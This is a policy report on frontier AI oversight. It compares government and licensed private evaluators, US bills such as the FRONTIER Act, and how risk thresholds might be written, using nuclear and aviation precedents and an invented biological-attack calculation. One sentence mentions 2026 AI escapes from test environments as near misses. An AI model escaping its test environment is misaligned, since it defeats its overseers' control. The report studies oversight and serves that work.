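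Private evaluators would also have to recruit from the same small group of specialists. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports licensed verifiers, expects a market to attract former engineers from AI companies, insurance veterans and experts from the world's AI safety institutes. If the new firms hired many people from the safety institutes, they would weaken the public evaluators. The other recruits would increase the total number of evaluators, especially engineers who would never take a government salary.

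The foundation traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic. In their scheme, the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete over how to achieve them. Competition could produce better tests, but developers are the customers and may prefer tests that are cheap and easy to pass. The government has to watch the results closely enough to punish regulators that compete by being lenient.

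### Secrets, salaries and politics

Governments have an advantage in testing for some weapons risks. Judging whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon may require secret information. The intelligence services also know which tools hostile states already have, so they can tell whether a model would add anything. Khan argues that these strengths are a reason for the government to carry out evaluations itself.

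She adds that the knowledge is hard to use. Agencies would need clearances, secure computers and data-sharing agreements, which do not yet exist in a usable form. Getting the right information to the testers may be harder than gathering it. American security clearances can take many months and are generally open only to citizens, which excludes many AI researchers. A private firm can employ cleared staff, as defence contractors do, but the government would still decide what they may see.

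The government is at a disadvantage on pay. Staff on the standard federal pay scale earn less than $200,000 a year, while experienced researchers at frontier developers can earn several times that. Congress can allow higher salaries for particular posts, and some specialists will accept less for public work. UK AISI has built a respected team inside government, so the problem is solvable, but it has had far more money than CAISI.

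FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that a June 2026 House draft would have authorised $100m a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2029, more than six times the office's 2026 funding. Congress would still have to provide the money separately, because an authorisation only permits the spending.

The risk of political pressure may be the strongest objection to relying on government testers in the United States. The administration removed one CAISI director after four days and stopped the office from publishing its assessments. A government may also want a favoured company to succeed, or may depend on the model being tested. Private evaluators are less exposed to government orders, and several of them are harder to silence than one office.

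Private auditors can still face political pressure, however. An official who can revoke a firm's licence can threaten its whole business, and a firm that hopes for government contracts has another reason to avoid displeasing officials. Congress could protect both government and private evaluators by requiring them to publish results on a fixed schedule, demanding written reasons for any dismissal or loss of licence, and letting courts review those decisions.

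Government and private evaluators could divide the work according to their strengths. Government staff could test for dangers that involve secret knowledge, since a private firm would depend on them for those tests anyway. Private evaluators could examine a developer's monitoring, security and management, including through embedded assessments, because long familiarity with the company matters more there than a security clearance. Government staff would still need to repeat some of the private work to tell good evaluators from bad ones.

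### Illinois and California

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier AI, according to Mondaq's *AI: The Washington Report* (2026). New York had dropped a similar requirement before finishing its own law.

OpenAI's federal blueprint draws on the three state laws and also includes a yearly audit. Khan objects that the auditor would check whether a developer had followed its own framework, but not whether the developer's public report was complete or its redactions justified. She suggests giving a regulator the unredacted report and having someone rule on disputed redactions.

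SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025 by Senator Jerry McNerney, proposed that the Attorney General designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI developers. As introduced, it offered certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury and property damage. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the least demanding certifier. Lenient certification could have reduced injured people's chances of compensation, so the bill depended heavily on the Attorney General's supervision.

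AB 1405, a more modest bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a public register of AI auditors, who would enrol with a state agency, and a way for people to report an auditor's misconduct. The register would make it easier to find out which auditors had a bad record, but it would not require developers to hire an auditor, and enrolment would not prove that an auditor was competent.

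### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed American bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), combines a developer's own auditor with a licensed one. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in the House in July, following a June draft. Under the draft, CAISI's director would have issued the licenses, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July bill gives that job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint.

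The first check applies to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $50m in revenue and at least $1bn in AI development spending over three years. Each would hire a third party every year to audit whether it had followed its own safety framework. The auditor and developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would have access to the records, staff and systems it needed, though the developer could require the auditor to read sensitive material on site. The developer would publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and send the Under Secretary an unredacted one.

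The second check is for "very large" developers, with more than $5bn in revenue and at least $10bn in AI development spending over the same period. They would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards were adequate. It would also cover risks from models used only inside the company. A developer that passed the first check by following its framework could still fail this one if the framework was poor.

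An IVO would have to report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and disclose any limits on its access. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it was doing about the recommendations, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether this was enough. Officials could see the unredacted report and the supporting material on request. If new information undermined an earlier conclusion, the IVO would have seven days to send a further report. A developer that broke these rules could be fined up to $1m a day for each violation.

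Under the bill, developers choose and pay the private firms that assess them. Its explicit ban on fees that depend on results covers the annual auditor, while the Under Secretary would have to write the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs. The section on IVOs sets no minimum term and doesn't prohibit replacing one, so a developer could drop a verifier that criticized it and hire another licensed firm. The government would already have the first firm's report, which limits what the developer would gain, but every verifier would still know that criticism could lose it the next contract.

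Two provisions, however, would discourage leniency. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified had inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a suitable remedy, and the developer had failed to act. A lenient verifier would therefore risk losing its business. The Under Secretary could also order a fresh assessment to reproduce an earlier finding, much like a back-check in Gujarat, though nothing requires officials to do this regularly.

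The bill would also protect licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. The exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which a victim would have to prove to a high standard. If a careless verifier missed a weakness that led to $10bn of damage but no injuries, nobody could sue it. Few firms might take the work without some protection, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But such broad immunity removes the threat of lawsuits that financial auditors face, and leaves the loss of a licence as the main deterrent to careless work.

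The *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office (2026) defends private verifiers as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes this model, welcomed the bill because it lets verifiers improve their methods instead of fixing one test in law. Fathom also wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. The bill treats the market for verifiers as uncertain and would require Congress's audit office to report every year on how many exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

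Representative Sam Liccardo said that both the large developers and safety advocates support third-party audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). There has been more disagreement over what should happen to state laws. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let more protective state laws stand. Illinois could then keep its audits if they were stricter than the federal ones.

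The revision would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so it was unclear whether the revision would change who chooses and pays the verifiers.

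### Anthropic's rules for evaluators

Anthropic, a developer, has proposed going further than the bill on some of these points. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) recommends requiring large developers to engage at least one qualified outside evaluator within six months of a law taking effect. Anthropic accepts that self-assessment is not enough, but acknowledges that a mature evaluation industry does not yet exist.

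The evaluator would read the unredacted versions of the latest risk report and system cards, use the developer's most capable models and question the company. It would then publish a review of the risk report, covering the quality of the reasoning, the redactions and any disagreement about the level of risk. It would have to protect confidential information, but could otherwise publish what it liked, including complaints about how the developer had behaved during the review. A developer would therefore gain less by dismissing the evaluator, because the evaluator could still explain publicly why it had lost the contract.

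Anthropic also addresses "evaluator shopping", in which developers look for the least demanding evaluator. Government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. Ratings would give evaluators a reason to care about their reputation with people other than their clients. But ratings would also give officials influence over evaluators that criticise companies the government favours, so the criteria and the reasons for each rating would need to be public.

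The framework suggests paying evaluators with government money or from a common industry fund. Together with random assignment, this would make the system similar to Gujarat's, but lawmakers could leave out either measure. If they adopted only the basic duty, each developer could still choose and pay its own evaluator. Under one of the enforcement options, an agency could at least act against a developer if the evaluator had too little access or was too closely tied to the developer.

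Anthropic would itself be subject to these rules, and a large company can afford audits more easily than a new competitor. The proposal limits that advantage by covering only developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500m a year from AI or spend over $1bn a year on AI research. It would also allow a public evaluator to replace the private ones. According to the framework, a government agency would ideally be able to test models and assess the overall risk itself.

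## What is a risk threshold, and how would one be written?

Whoever tests a model needs a limit to compare the results with. Lawmakers and developers have mostly set limits on computing power or on what a model can do. A risk threshold would instead limit the expected harm from a model.

### Compute, capability and risk

| Threshold | What it measures | Example | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute** | Operations used in training | 10^25 in the EU, 10^26 in California | Deciding which models to examine |
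| **Capability** | What the model can do | The model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon | Deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards |
| **Risk** | How likely and how severe the harm is | The model must not raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people by more than 1 in 10,000 | Judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

The capability and risk examples are illustrations, not rules in force.

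*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), written at GovAI, gives the fullest account of how these thresholds fit together. It treats compute as a rough proxy for capability, and capability as a better but still imperfect proxy for risk. Tests can measure a model's capabilities, but estimating its risk also requires knowing how many people would misuse it, how skilled they are and how well society can defend itself. Two equally capable models can therefore pose very different risks, for example if one runs behind strict access controls and anyone can download the other.

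Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is too much. Analysts would then build a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI system's ability to a harm, such as from answering laboratory questions to a terrorist group releasing a pathogen. They would use it to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit unless the developer added safeguards. That level would become the capability threshold, and evaluators would test for it.

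A company could also estimate the risk of a particular release and compare it directly with the limit. Other industries usually work this way. The paper recommends it for AI only as a supplement, in case a capability threshold turns out to be wrong or out of date.

In both uses, the authors want the risk threshold to inform decisions without determining them, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. Exceeding the threshold might oblige a company to notify its board or the regulator, or to run deeper tests, but would not automatically block a release. As the estimates improve, decision-makers could rely on them more. The weakness is that a company can always dismiss an inconvenient estimate as unreliable, though a duty to notify the regulator would at least mean that someone outside the company heard that claim.

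Other specialists seem to share this caution. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Using risk thresholds to inform deployment decisions averaged 1.22. A strict rule against deploying any system that exceeds a risk threshold averaged 0.00, which could reflect indifference or an even split. The experts also agreed that reliable methods for estimating the risks are lacking (1.23). The survey is only partly independent support, because it shares an author with the 2024 paper, took some of its definitions from it and did not ask whether thresholds were a suitable tool at all.

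### Nuclear power

American nuclear regulators worked for about three decades without a numerical limit on risk. A 1954 law required "adequate protection" of the public but did not define it. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, officials approved reactors without quantifying the risk they were accepting. They had no method for doing so until an October 1975 study estimated the probability of chains of equipment failures and human errors that could lead to a serious accident.

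After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's advisory committee on reactor safety drafted trial limits. For each risk, it set a goal and a higher level that would be unacceptable. For delayed deaths from cancer, the goal was fewer than two for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, roughly a large plant's output in a year, and the upper limit was ten. The committee compared this with pollution from coal, which would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people for the same amount of electricity.

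The committee also proposed limits on dangerous conditions inside the reactor, including a goal of no more than one large-scale fuel melt in 10,000 reactor-years. A fuel melt may not kill anyone, but engineers can estimate its probability more confidently than they can estimate deaths. Capability thresholds could serve a similar purpose for AI if analysts had worked out how each capability relates to the harm.

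The final policy of 1986 tied the goals to risks that people already faced. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents combined. Americans then had roughly a 5 in 10,000 chance of accidental death each year, so the limit was about 5 in 10 million a year. For people living within ten miles, a second goal limited the risk of fatal cancer from a plant's operation to 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

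Analysts can use these goals because national statistics show how many people die from other causes, and decades of records show how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail. The commission uses the goals to judge whether plants in general need new safety requirements, not to decide whether each plant is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite this as a precedent for using risk thresholds indirectly.

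### Aviation and British safety law

Koessler and colleagues cite guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration that the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. This limit looks stricter than an equivalent annual limit because it is stated per hour. An aircraft that flew nonstop for a year at the limit would have about a 1 in 114,000 chance of such a failure.

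Engineers measure how often individual parts fail and calculate the chance that enough of them fail together, because nobody can fly a new aircraft for a billion hours to check. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The calculation badly underestimates the risk if a single fault can disable both systems. The strictest limit applies only if someone recognises that a failure would be catastrophic. Boeing had put an unwanted activation of MCAS, the system involved in both 737 MAX crashes, in a less severe category, so it did not apply that limit.

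The same paper reports that British nuclear regulation uses two limits. A risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until the cost of another would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. Applying the limits requires the same kind of failure records as in America, and applying the rule between them also requires estimates of each measure's cost and how much it would reduce the risk.

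The middle band makes the exact numbers less critical, since an operator just below the upper limit must still reduce risk as far as is "reasonably practicable". But critics call that test vague and say it can stifle innovation.

Many regulators now limit the risk to any one person to 1 in a million a year, often because they copied the figure from one another. They agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. Koessler and colleagues cite a comparison of limits for accidents with 1,000 deaths. A British limit for transporting dangerous substances treats a yearly chance of 1 in a million as acceptable, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels requires 1 in 100 billion. The hazards differ, but engineering alone can hardly explain a 100,000-fold gap. A regulator with good failure data can check whether a plant meets its limit, but can't determine from those data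 what the limit should be.

### What the wording has to settle

Besides setting a number, the drafters of an AI risk threshold would have to say which harms count, over what period and where. Nuclear safety goals can cover the people living near a plant, but someone on another continent can misuse an AI model, so the limit would probably have to cover harm worldwide. A 12-month period would suit company planning but might miss a weapon that takes three years to build.

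The number also has to fit the range of events it covers. American regulators once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. The total hardly changed, but a launch with a lot of debris and little gas could fail under the old rule and pass under the new one. An AI rule with separate limits for biological and cyber risks would raise the same issue.

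Drafters must also decide how direct the link between the model and the harm must be. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the case is fairly clear. If the model puts someone out of work and that person later commits a crime, most people would not blame the developer. The paper offers the option of counting only direct effects, but acknowledges that the line can be blurry.

The baseline may be the hardest part to agree on. Cyberattacks and terrorism existed before AI, so it makes sense to count only the risk that a model adds. Koessler and colleagues say the limit should state this increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. But if the baseline includes competitors' models, as it does in several developers' frameworks, every company can argue that its model adds little risk because a rival already sells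 a similar one.

### An invented example

Suppose a government's risk threshold is that releasing a model must not add more than 0.0001 successful biological attacks a year worldwide, which equals one extra attack every 10,000 years. The figures in this example are invented.

Fifty capable attackers try each year, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without the model. The model doubles that chance for anyone who gets past its safeguards, which adds another 1 in 10,000. The safeguards stop 90% of the attackers, so five get through. The added risk is:

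50 × 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.0005 successful attacks a year

This is five times the threshold, so the developer would have to improve its safeguards. If they stopped 98% of attackers, only one a year would get through, and the added risk would be 50 × 0.02 × 0.0001 = 0.0001, which would just meet the threshold.

The developer can test two of these inputs. A human uplift study could indicate how much the model helps, and red teaming could show how often people get past the safeguards, though real attackers may be more skilled or persistent than the testers. The intelligence services would need to estimate the number of attackers. The hardest input to establish is the base rate, which is each attacker's chance of success without the model. A tenfold error in it can change whether the estimated risk exceeds the threshold.

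| Base rate | Added risk if safeguards stop 90% | Added risk if safeguards stop 98% |
|---|---|---|
| **1 in 100,000** | 0.00005 (meets the threshold) | 0.00001 (meets it) |
| **1 in 10,000** | 0.0005 (five times too high) | 0.0001 (just meets it) |
| **1 in 1,000** | 0.005 (fifty times too high) | 0.001 (ten times too high) |

History would not show which row is right. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, there would be one successful attack every 200 years on average, so a few decades without one would prove little. Even at 1 in 1,000, there would be a 22% chance of no successful attack in 30 years.

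This threshold applies to each model separately, so it doesn't limit the total risk from all models. Suppose five developers each release a model that just meets it, and an attacker who fails to get past one model's safeguards tries the next. If the safeguards fail independently, almost 10% of attackers will get past at least one of them. The five models together would then add nearly five times the risk that the government allowed for each. A government that wanted to limit the total would have to set a stricter threshold for each model or a shared one for the whole industry.

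### How developers write their thresholds

Developers' published frameworks rarely contain the numbers that such a calculation needs. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frameworks on how well they defined the amount of risk the company would tolerate. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. The other nine scored below 10%.

The better frameworks describe how bad an outcome would have to be to count as severe. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. xAI's figures for misuse were more than 100 deaths or over $1bn of damage. Meta listed outcomes to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. But no company paired a level of harm with a probability that the company would accept. California's SB 53 also gives figures for deaths and damage but sets no probability,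 requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

Most companies' capability thresholds were also vague. Many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help would be meaningful. OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research was more precise. It required a jump between model generations in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's threshold became less precise. An earlier version of its framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, but the next version referred only to "historical rates".

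No company stated a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse either, such as blocking more than 99% of attempts to get round them. In the invented example, the difference between stopping 90% and 98% of attackers decided whether the model could be released. An outsider reading these frameworks could not tell which of those two rates a company considered good enough.

These grades cover frameworks published by 2025, and some have changed since. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced the version that Stelling and colleagues had graded. The EU's Code of Practice also lets the developer decide what level of risk is acceptable.

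### When nobody knows the probabilities

Critics of risk thresholds object that nobody can estimate the probabilities well enough. Koessler and colleagues accept much of this, noting that past incidents provide little data, researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail, and rare disasters are hard to predict in any field. The information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which know more about hostile groups and weak points in national defences.

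A false estimate can also do harm. In the example, a developer whose safeguards stop 90% of attackers could pass by improving them or by finding an expert who puts the base rate ten times lower. The second option is much cheaper, and the resulting calculation would look just as scientific. The paper suggests having different assessors estimate each stage of an attack, so that no one person can skew the overall estimate, and having regulators check the estimates or make their own.

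Supporters reply that a company can't avoid judging how much risk is acceptable by choosing a capability threshold. Suppose a developer promises that its safeguards will stop 90% of attackers once a model can double their chance of success. If the middle row of the table is right, the developer has accepted 0.0005 extra attacks a year, whether or not it did the calculation. American officials likewise accepted an implicit level of risk when they licensed reactors before 1975. Stating the number lets other people challenge it and lets a company see whether it is stricter about one danger than another. It can also show that a capability threshold is too strict, for example because few people who could misuse the ability have access to the model.

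The reply shows that every safety rule accepts some level of risk, but it doesn't improve the estimates. A risk threshold would therefore be more useful for some harms than for others. Cybercrime is common enough to provide some data on how often attacks succeed and what they cost. Mass-casualty biological attacks are too rare for that. For loss of control, there are no attackers to count, and in its framework Google DeepMind expressly declined to attach risk acceptance criteria to its thresholds for misaligned models. Analysts could at least start to record near misses such as the 2026 escapes from test environments.

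Where the estimates are poor, a regulator could ask for a range instead of a single figure. If the whole range is below the threshold, the estimate supports a release, and if the whole range is above it, the developer has to do more. If the range includes the threshold, the estimate doesn't settle whether the threshold is met, as in the example with safeguards that stop 98% of attackers. To meet the threshold even at the highest base rate in the table, the safeguards would have to stop 99.8% of attackers. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence would take about 1,500 independent, realistic attempts to get past the safeguards, all of which fail.

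## Can government standardise the testing without deciding how much risk is acceptable?

A government could specify how testers should make 1,500 attempts to get past a model's safeguards without saying how many attackers those safeguards must stop. Its rules would cover how skilled the testers must be, what counts as getting past a safeguard and how to report the result. Somebody else would decide whether the result was good enough.

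Under this proposal, a technical body writes the test methods, sets the reporting format and checks that evaluators are competent. It may also run tests itself. A separate authority, such as a regulator or a minister, decides how much risk is acceptable. The technical body could report that a model doubles a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task, but it could not declare that risk acceptable or order the developer to fix it.

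Other industries already have standards that regulate how companies assess risk without setting the acceptable level. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't tell them what level to choose. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compared such standards with five AI developers' safety frameworks and found that the frameworks often didn't explain why the company had chosen a threshold or how a test result translated into the likelihood and severity of harm. A standard could force developers to write that reasoning down, but they would still decide how much risk is acceptable unless the law gave that decision to someone else.

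### Why keep the two jobs apart?

In 2024 British ministers were planning to give UK AISI a legal footing. *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), by the Tony Blair Institute and academic co-authors, urged them not to make it a regulator. The paper recommended an independent technical body with operational freedom and limited political control. AISI would develop tests, promote international standards and support outside assessments. It could also report publicly on whether developers were complying, but existing regulators or, for the time being, ministers would impose any penalties.

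Their main reason was that UK AISI depends on a trusting working relationship with developers, which they thought it would lose if it had the power to punish. Employees of Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft contributed to the paper, and developers have their own reasons to prefer an evaluator without powers. The argument also loses some force once the law compels access, because the evaluator no longer needs goodwill to get hold of a model, though it still needs goodwill to hear what engineers think is wrong with it.

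The paper does not entirely separate standardising tests from deciding how much risk is acceptable. It suggests that expert bodies such as UK AISI could help make technical decisions, including those about thresholds. Setting a threshold that only selects models for testing is a fairly technical matter, but setting one that determines when a developer must add safeguards involves judging how much risk is tolerable.

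The British bill has made little progress since. The UK government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill.

The administration interfered with CAISI even though CAISI has never had the power to block a model, which casts doubt on supporters' further hope that an evaluator without regulatory powers will attract less political interference. No statute protects CAISI's budget, staff or right to publish. The Tony Blair Institute paper describes the same problem in Britain, where the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was supposed to become independent but never did, and says this made the centre less effective.

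Standardised testing could also let several authorities use the same results. The European Commission, the state of Illinois and a federal agency could all start from one set of measurements, even if they tolerated different levels of risk. Developers would face fewer repeated tests, and a shared method would make it easier to notice a private evaluator whose results were always more favourable than everyone else's.

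Good measurements may also have to come before good rules. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an early 2025 newsletter essay, describes a hospital that wants to buy an AI system. The state regulator tells the hospital to do a good job and write a report, but neither knows how to measure a good job. The essay proposes a government evaluator that develops the tests but has no regulatory powers, so that regulators can write specific requirements. The author is sceptical of heavy regulation, so support for such a body extends beyond people who want stricter rules.

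The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged CAISI that would test models and warn the president and the National Security Council directly about severe threats. Its director could also call emergency meetings of senior officials. The president would still make the decision, but the director would have more influence than a laboratory that sends in a report, because the director could put a model at the top of the president's agenda.

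### What the Americans concluded in 1983

American regulators argued about the same division of labour in the 1970s, after bitter disputes over chemicals such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. Companies and campaigners accused agencies of distorting the science to support the policies the agencies wanted. Congress asked for a study of whether a separate organisation should assess the risks, and the National Research Council published it in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, often called the Red Book.

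The committee behind it defined risk assessment as using facts to estimate harm to health, and risk management as deciding what to do about it, taking account of costs, engineering and politics. It wanted agencies to distinguish clearly between the two, but advised against moving risk assessment into a separate organisation.

The committee gave several reasons. Assessors and regulators need to talk to each other, because a regulator may misread an estimate and an assessor may not know which options the regulator is considering. Separate organisations also have different priorities, so assessments arrive late or address the wrong question. The committee said it had seen these problems where assessors worked outside the regulator. It also worried that a regulator that always relied on outsiders would lose its own scientists, though it had not observed this.

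The committee's most fundamental objection was that a new organisation would not separate science from policy. If a chemical causes tumours in rats at high doses, and nobody has data on people exposed to low doses, the assessor has to choose a mathematical model to estimate the risk to those people. Some models give much higher estimates than others, and choosing a cautious one is partly a policy decision. The committee argued that assessors in a new organisation would still have to make that decision, and the organisation would have to become politically accountable for it.

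The committee therefore recommended common guidelines that settle such choices in advance for all agencies, allowing exceptions when the evidence justifies them. Agencies would explain their choices in writing, and independent scientists would review the major assessments. A central board would draft and update the guidelines.

This supports only half of the AI proposal, because the committee wanted a central body for methods but wanted each regulator to keep its own assessors. It also admitted that it had little hard evidence and that no arrangement it looked at was clearly better than another. Some of its worries don't apply to AI in the United States or Britain, where there is no established frontier AI regulator whose work a separate evaluator would disrupt. Its warning about delay applies more strongly to AI, because a frontier model may be out of date in months, while a chemical stays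 the same for decades.

The Environmental Protection Agency adopted guidelines for assessing cancer risks in 1986, and one of its research offices came to run a central database of chemical assessments for the rest of the agency. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned that the database was at serious risk of becoming obsolete. Staff had finished four assessments in two years and had 70 under way. Reviews by the White House budget office and other agencies contributed to the delays. So even a technical office that made no regulatory decisions attracted political attention, because people knew that regulators would base their decisions on its numbers.

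### European food law

The EU chose the separation that the American committee had rejected. In the 1990s the BSE ("mad cow") crisis badly damaged public trust in food regulators, who seemed to have put farmers' interests ahead of health. A 2002 law created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to assess risks and left decisions to the European Commission and the member states. These decision-makers must take EFSA's opinion into account but may also consider factors such as cost, ethics, tradition and whether inspectors could enforce a rule.

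The separation has held in the sense that the deciders do not automatically follow the scientific advice. EFSA gave a favourable opinion on a genetically modified maize, 1507, in 2005. Eight years later, the Commission still had not put a decision on growing it through the required procedure, and an EU court ruled that it had unlawfully failed to act. EFSA had done its job and the remaining obstacle was clearly political, but knowing the cause of such a delay would do little to help a developer waiting to release a model.

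The science still involves judgement under this system. In 2023 EFSA cut its safe daily limit for bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics, by a factor of 20,000. Germany's risk assessment institute calculated a limit 1,000 times higher than EFSA's. The two institutes disagreed partly about whether certain changes in the immune systems of mice should count as harm. Neither was deciding what to ban, but the choice between their limits made a very large difference to the regulators making that decision.

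When the European Food Safety Authority and a national body disagree on a point of substance, EU law requires them either to resolve the disagreement or to publish a joint document explaining what they disagree about and where the data are uncertain. AI institutes in different countries could do the same when they get different results from the same model.

EFSA also depends heavily on studies that companies pay for. After a long public dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate, the EU changed the law to make companies notify EFSA of certain studies before starting them, which makes it harder to hide an unfavourable result. Frontier developers run most of the tests on their own models, so a reporting standard for AI would need a similar rule.

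### What government can standardise now

Official guidance on AI testing is recent, voluntary and mostly about the simplest kind of test. CAISI's main document is a draft, AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks, in which a model is given a fixed set of questions or tasks. NIST accepted comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge.

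A companion document, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), describes statistical methods for working out how uncertain a benchmark score is. The methods estimate how difficult each question is and separate the sources of variation in the results. NIST illustrates them with 22 frontier models on three common benchmarks.

The document distinguishes a model's accuracy on one set of questions from its accuracy on the wider range of questions that the set represents. Suppose a model gets 160 out of 200 questions right, a score of 80%. If the 200 questions are a random sample of a much larger field, the 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy across that field is about 74% to 86%. An official who had set a threshold at 82% could not tell from this test whether the model had crossed it. Future Ethics, a research lab,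 explains in its summary that evaluators should say which statistical model they chose and what it assumes, and should sometimes report more than one.

In August 2026 NIST also launched a programme that tests models on data their developers have never seen (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). This stops a model from scoring well because the answers were in its training data. The first tests cover image analysis in areas such as quantum science and have little to do with dangerous capabilities. The method would suit those too, and a government can publish how it tests while keeping the questions secret.

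Another NIST draft from the same month gives organisations a four-stage method for designing evaluations around their own goals, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). That suits a hospital choosing software, but it would not produce comparable results for five frontier developers unless someone gave them all the same goals.

Government institutes from ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its best-practice document of July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), doesn't cover how to interpret results. That omission fits the idea of separating measurement from decisions. The document also leaves out how to build an evaluation, how to test safeguards and most of what is special about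 testing agents, for which it refers readers to other guides.

These gaps matter because many of the greatest worries about frontier models concern agents and safeguards. An agent's result depends on its tools, the time limit and the test environment as well as the model. Princeton University researchers offered CAISI their findings on agent reliability in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). An agent that usually succeeds may still fail in unpredictable ways, which an average score would not show.

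Checking evaluators' competence may be easier. NIST already runs a voluntary programme that accredits private testing laboratories in other fields. An accreditor could give AI evaluators a model whose abilities it knew and see whether they found those abilities. It would not have to decide how much ability is too much.

### The argument from inductive risk

The main objection to the proposal is that measuring danger requires some judgement about which mistakes matter. The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic argument in 1953, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide how much is enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Rudner pointed out that we would want much stronger evidence that a drug did not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles had no defects.

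Philosophers call the risk of making such a mistake "inductive risk". A little arithmetic shows how it affects an AI evaluator that has to report a model as either dangerous or not dangerous. To keep the expected cost of mistakes as low as possible, the evaluator should report "dangerous" whenever the probability of danger is above:

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger)

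If missing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the cut-off for reporting a model as dangerous is a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50%. Two evaluators could agree that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, yet one would report it as dangerous and the other would clear it because they weigh the two mistakes differently.

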